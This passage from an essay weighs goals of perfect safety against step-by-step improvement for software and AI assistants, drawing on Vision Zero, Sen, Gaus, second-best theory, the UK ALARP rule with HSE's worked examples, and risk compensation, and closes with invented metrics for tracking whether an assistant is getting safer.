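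The traffic researcher Rune Elvik criticized Vision Zero on different grounds in 1999, warning that eliminating one cause of death at any price could use up money that would have prevented more deaths elsewhere. His calculation relied on a loose statistical link between a country's income and its death rate, so it doesn't show that Vision Zero has caused deaths. But the warning applies to software too. A company that spends its whole security budget on removing the last memory errors may leave its staff's passwords unprotected.

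### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Zero road deaths is a well-defined goal even for dangers nobody had thought of in 1997, such as rental electric scooters, because anyone can recognise a death on one and count it. Perfect safety for an open-ended assistant has no such measure, because a new task can make an action harmful that nobody had considered harmful before. Engineers can therefore aim for less harm, but they can't measure how far an assistant is from perfect safety on tasks nobody has given it.

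The comparison still holds for particular harms. An assistant's developers can aim for zero deaths, zero memory errors or zero payments without the account holder's consent, and count how many of each occur. Each goal is precise and measurable, however varied the assistant's work becomes.

Karin Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), who earlier published as Edvardsson, recommends in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* combining an inspiring general goal, which can provide motivation, with precise smaller goals that guide the work. But meeting the smaller goals has to bring people closer to the general one. In her example, a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes aims to raise the percentage of sex crimes it solves, and does so by deleting unsolved cases from its list after three weeks. A software company could make the same mistake by aiming for fewer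 open vulnerability reports and closing every report that is a month old.

### Comparing systems without knowing the perfect one

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen went further in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), arguing that people can do without the perfect case. In Valentini's summary, Sen holds that knowing what a perfectly just society looks like is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two imperfect ones. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. Similarly, as Kamm recounts in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, judging a particular Picasso against a particular Van Gogh doesn't require an idea of the perfect picture.

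His argument works well for many software decisions. A file-delivery program that can read one file is safer than an otherwise identical one that can read the whole disk, and engineers can see this without describing a perfectly safe computer.

A reviewer in La Vie des idées suggests the reply that everyone already agrees on how to measure mountains, but choosing the measure is part of the problem of justice. The same is true of safety. If one assistant leaks fewer secrets and another deletes fewer photographs, somebody has to decide how much a secret or a photograph matters. Sen accepts that some comparisons may have no answer. His argument requires only enough clear cases to make improvement possible, and least authority provides many.

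### Dead ends

People who accept only improvements can still fall short of the best outcome. The philosopher A. John Simmons replied to Sen in 2010 that a climber who always goes up may end up on a minor summit. To reach the highest peak, the climber has to know roughly where it is and sometimes go down first.

Software teams face this problem when they divide an old program into compartments. Suppose the program carries a risk of €700 a year, and no further small repair would reduce it. A version with proper compartments would carry a risk of €200 a year, but it takes a year to build. During that year the team has to run unfinished code next to the old code, which raises the risk to €900. If the team never accepts an increase, the risk will stay at €700 a year. Accepting an extra €200 for one year saves €500 in every later year, so the team recovers the loss about five months after finishing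 the new version.

The political philosopher Gaus (2018) argues that such choices are almost unavoidable when the parts of a system affect one another. In his example, a society can run each of four areas through markets, officials or votes, which gives 81 possible arrangements. At present, officials run public services and markets run the rest, and Gaus gives this society an invented justice score of 50. The ideal scores 100 and has people vote on everything except the supply of private goods. Putting public services to a vote would bring the society closer to the ideal, but while incomes are still unequal the rich might control the vote, and the score could fall to 40. Letting officials set incomes might raise the score to 60 but would move the society away from the ideal. Gaus uses the example to show that improving a society and bringing it closer to the ideal can require opposite steps.

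He also doubts that anyone can know the ideal well enough to aim for it, since it differs so much from anything people have tried. "As we approach the ideal, it changes before our eyes," he writes. This fits an open-ended system, where each new task can change what counts as safe.

*Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens, 2026) tested the two strategies, aiming for the ideal and taking only improving steps, in computer simulations of possible societies. When groups could move freely and knew everything about the alternatives, those aiming for the ideal always reached it. Those taking only improving steps failed to reach it in a significant majority of cases, and on average they stopped well short of it. In simulations with obstacles, groups aiming for the ideal also failed fairly often, and those that succeeded sometimes suffered heavy losses on the way.

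The simulations show that step-by-step improvement can have serious drawbacks, but the simulated groups that sought the ideal had a great advantage over software engineers because they knew where it was. Engineers can know this for a part with a fixed job, such as an operating-system kernel, and it may be worth accepting some temporary risk to replace a bad part. For the assistant as a whole, they have at best an ideal that they will have to revise.

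### When removing a defect makes things worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theorem known as the theory of second best. If the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting all the others can be worse than leaving some of those unmet too. For example, a monopoly that pollutes a river charges too much and so sells too little. Breaking it up would correct this, but the extra production would cause more pollution, and the result could be worse overall.

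Encryption can have the same effect in software. In an ideal office, every program would be trustworthy and would encrypt its messages. Suppose instead that an unidentified program at a company leaks secrets, and a filter catches the leaks by reading outgoing messages. If the company encrypts all messages before they reach the filter, it may prevent eavesdropping that costs €100 a year but let through leaks that cost €500. Encryption is still generally a good idea, but this company would first need to move the filter or find the leaking program.

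Given the theorem, we can't assume that a repair helps when the parts of a system interact, though the theorem doesn't imply that repairs usually backfire. Gaus uses a mathematical model from biology, Stuart Kauffman's NK model, in which N is the number of parts and K is the number of other parts that affect each one. If K is 0, each part contributes to the total separately, so single changes can keep improving the system until it has the best version of every part. If every part affects every other, changing one part can raise or lower the total almost at random.

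This gives designers another reason to limit authority. When a program can affect only a few others, K is low, so engineers who repair it can better predict how the repair will affect the whole system. Restricting access therefore makes later improvements more reliable, as well as reducing the damage a fault can do.

### A stopping rule without an ideal

Anyone who keeps making improvements needs to know when to stop. British law sets a stopping point short of perfection by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety specialists usually phrase this as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

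The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would let an employer refuse any measure that costs more than it saves. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

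HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* contains a worked example. A chemical plant has 25 years left to run, and each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion. HSE puts a value on each kind of injury, in 2003 prices:

| Harm | People | Value for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 |
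| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £60,000 |
| All | 360 | | £37,134,000 |

The expected harm over the plant's remaining life is

£37,134,000 × 1/100,000 × 25 ≈ £9,283

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support spending up to that amount to eliminate the risk. HSE multiplies that amount by a disproportion factor, which is higher for greater dangers and is unlikely to exceed 10 in this case. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000, and would have to justify using a smaller factor. HSE also quotes a court's opinion that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

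The same rule can guide software decisions. Suppose a company could isolate its assistant's access to customer records for €40,000. This would reduce the yearly chance of a €500,000 leak from 1% to 0.1% for five years, so the expected benefit is 0.009 × €500,000 × 5 = €22,500. The measure would cost about 1.8 times its expected benefit. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the company would have to adopt it under a disproportion factor of 2.

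If the original chance of a leak was only 0.2%, and isolation would still prevent nine leaks in ten, the benefit falls to €4,500 and the cost is almost nine times as much. HSE therefore expects employers to test how far their conclusion depends on uncertain figures. For most software hazards the uncertainty is greater, and nobody can include an unknown hazard in the calculation. In most workplaces inspectors avoid such calculations by checking whether the employer follows established good practice, but a new technology may not have any established practice to follow.

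Employers also can't meet the standard by moving the danger elsewhere. According to the HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, they must subtract from a measure's benefits any risk it transfers to other people. If the company protects its own computers by having a supplier open suspicious attachments, the added risk to the supplier counts against the measure.

HSE states that ALARP "does not represent zero risk". ALARP also does not require standards to rise every year, but a measure can become reasonably practicable when it gets cheaper. A proof that takes 11 person-years, as seL4's first proof did, costs €1.1 million at €100,000 per person-year, which is out of proportion if it prevents €50,000 of expected harm. If AI can write the same proof for €10,000, a company has no good reason to refuse. The rule therefore produces improvement for as long as people keep inventing cheaper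 protection, even though it sets no ideal to aim for.

### When safer cooperation leads to more cooperation

Duettmann and colleagues write of reducing aggregate risk, but their diagrams show a fixed set of programs and resources. In practice people connect more programs as it becomes safer to do so. If n is the number of interactions in a year and r the expected harm from each, the total expected harm is n × r. Suppose better designs halve r and people respond by tripling n:

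3n × r/2 = 1.5 × n × r

Each interaction is twice as safe, and the total expected harm is 50% higher.

People may still be better off when total expected harm rises, provided the extra interactions are valuable enough. If 1,000 interactions are worth €1 each and carry €0.10 of expected harm each, the net benefit is €900. With 3,000 interactions of the same value and €0.05 of expected harm each, total expected harm rises from €100 to €150, but the net benefit rises to €2,850. If the added 2,000 interactions are worth only €0.02 each, the net benefit instead falls to €890, because the expected harm of each one exceeds its value.

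It also matters who suffers the harm. The person who sends an extra file gets the benefit, while a leak may hurt a customer who never agreed to the risk. Duettmann and colleagues defend voluntary cooperation by arguing that nobody involved prefers the old situation. That defence weakens as the total harm to outsiders grows, even if the net benefit is large.

The number of possible connections between programs can grow faster than the number of programs. Ten programs form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950, which is 110 times as many. If every pair cooperates, making each pair a hundred times safer still leaves the total risk 10% higher than with ten programs.

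People easily confuse the number of deaths with the risk per person, as in this example from road traffic. Gullström (2026), in *WHO*, reports that the world has over a billion more vehicles than in 2011 and had 1.16 million road deaths last year. He describes a 21% fall as applying both to deaths and to the risk of dying. If the 21% refers to the risk per person, total deaths fell by only about 8%, because the population grew by about a sixth.

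### How people use added safety

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully, which economists call risk compensation. He concluded that American rules requiring seat belts and other equipment had not reduced road deaths overall, because more pedestrian deaths and more accidents offset the drop in deaths among car occupants.

Later evidence is mixed. In a trial with taxis in Munich, drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as drivers without them. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat belt laws had saved lives, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people more. Drivers seem more likely to compensate when they can feel the difference, as with better brakes, and compensation often cancels only part of the benefit.

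Computer users compensate too. When Polaris users left macros switched on, they were giving up some of the added safety to make their work easier, which is reasonable. Users would have to behave almost seven times as dangerously to cancel the gain from a measure that removes 85% of the risk, but only 25% more dangerously if it removes 20%.

David Woods, who studies how people manage complex systems, calls a similar effect in organisations the law of stretched systems. When a technology makes work easier or safer, organisations tend to use the improvement to do more work, faster, until they are at their limit again. Suppose an employee spends six minutes checking each of 80 AI-written plans a day, which fills eight hours. A new tool cuts the time to three minutes per plan. If the company then assigns 160 plans, the employee still has no spare time for the one strange plan that needs half an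 hour. The tool makes the work safer only if the company leaves some of the saved time unused.

Safety measures can still reduce harm in daily use despite compensation and stretching, but laboratory tests will often overstate the reduction, so a company has to measure the harm again after people have adapted.

### What would count as success

Since no single figure covers all five meanings, a company that wants to know whether its assistant is getting safer has to track several. Here is an invented example:

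| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 million | 3 million |
| Total harm | €100,000 | €150,000 |
| Harm per request | €0.10 | €0.05 |
| Harm when testers repeat the requests of year 1 in isolation | €100,000 | €40,000 |
| Failures on the first attempt at a new kind of task | 8 of 400 | 5 of 500 |
| Largest loss that one request could cause | €20,000 | €5,000 |

The assistant makes each act of cooperation less risky. It also does the old work at less risk if it completes the same requests. This second comparison is fairer because the mix of tasks hasn't changed. The smaller maximum loss suggests that the company has limited the assistant's authority. Total harm has risen, so whether the year was a success for everyone depends on what the extra requests were worth and who bore the losses from the failures.

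If the positive half of Duettmann and colleagues' claim is right, designers should see improvements like these when they limit authority. That half would be wrong if the harm from the same work stayed as high after people adapted to the restrictions, or if it fell only because the assistant stopped doing useful things.

First attempts at new kinds of task provide the most direct evidence about Duettmann and colleagues' denial that perfect safety is achievable. The failure rate in the example falls from 2% to 1%, but with so few failures, a drop this large would arise by chance about one time in five. If the rate kept falling for many years while the tasks became harder, the denial would look too pessimistic, at least for harms that people can recognise and count. Even then, nobody could tell from the figures whether the rate would continue towards zero or level off.
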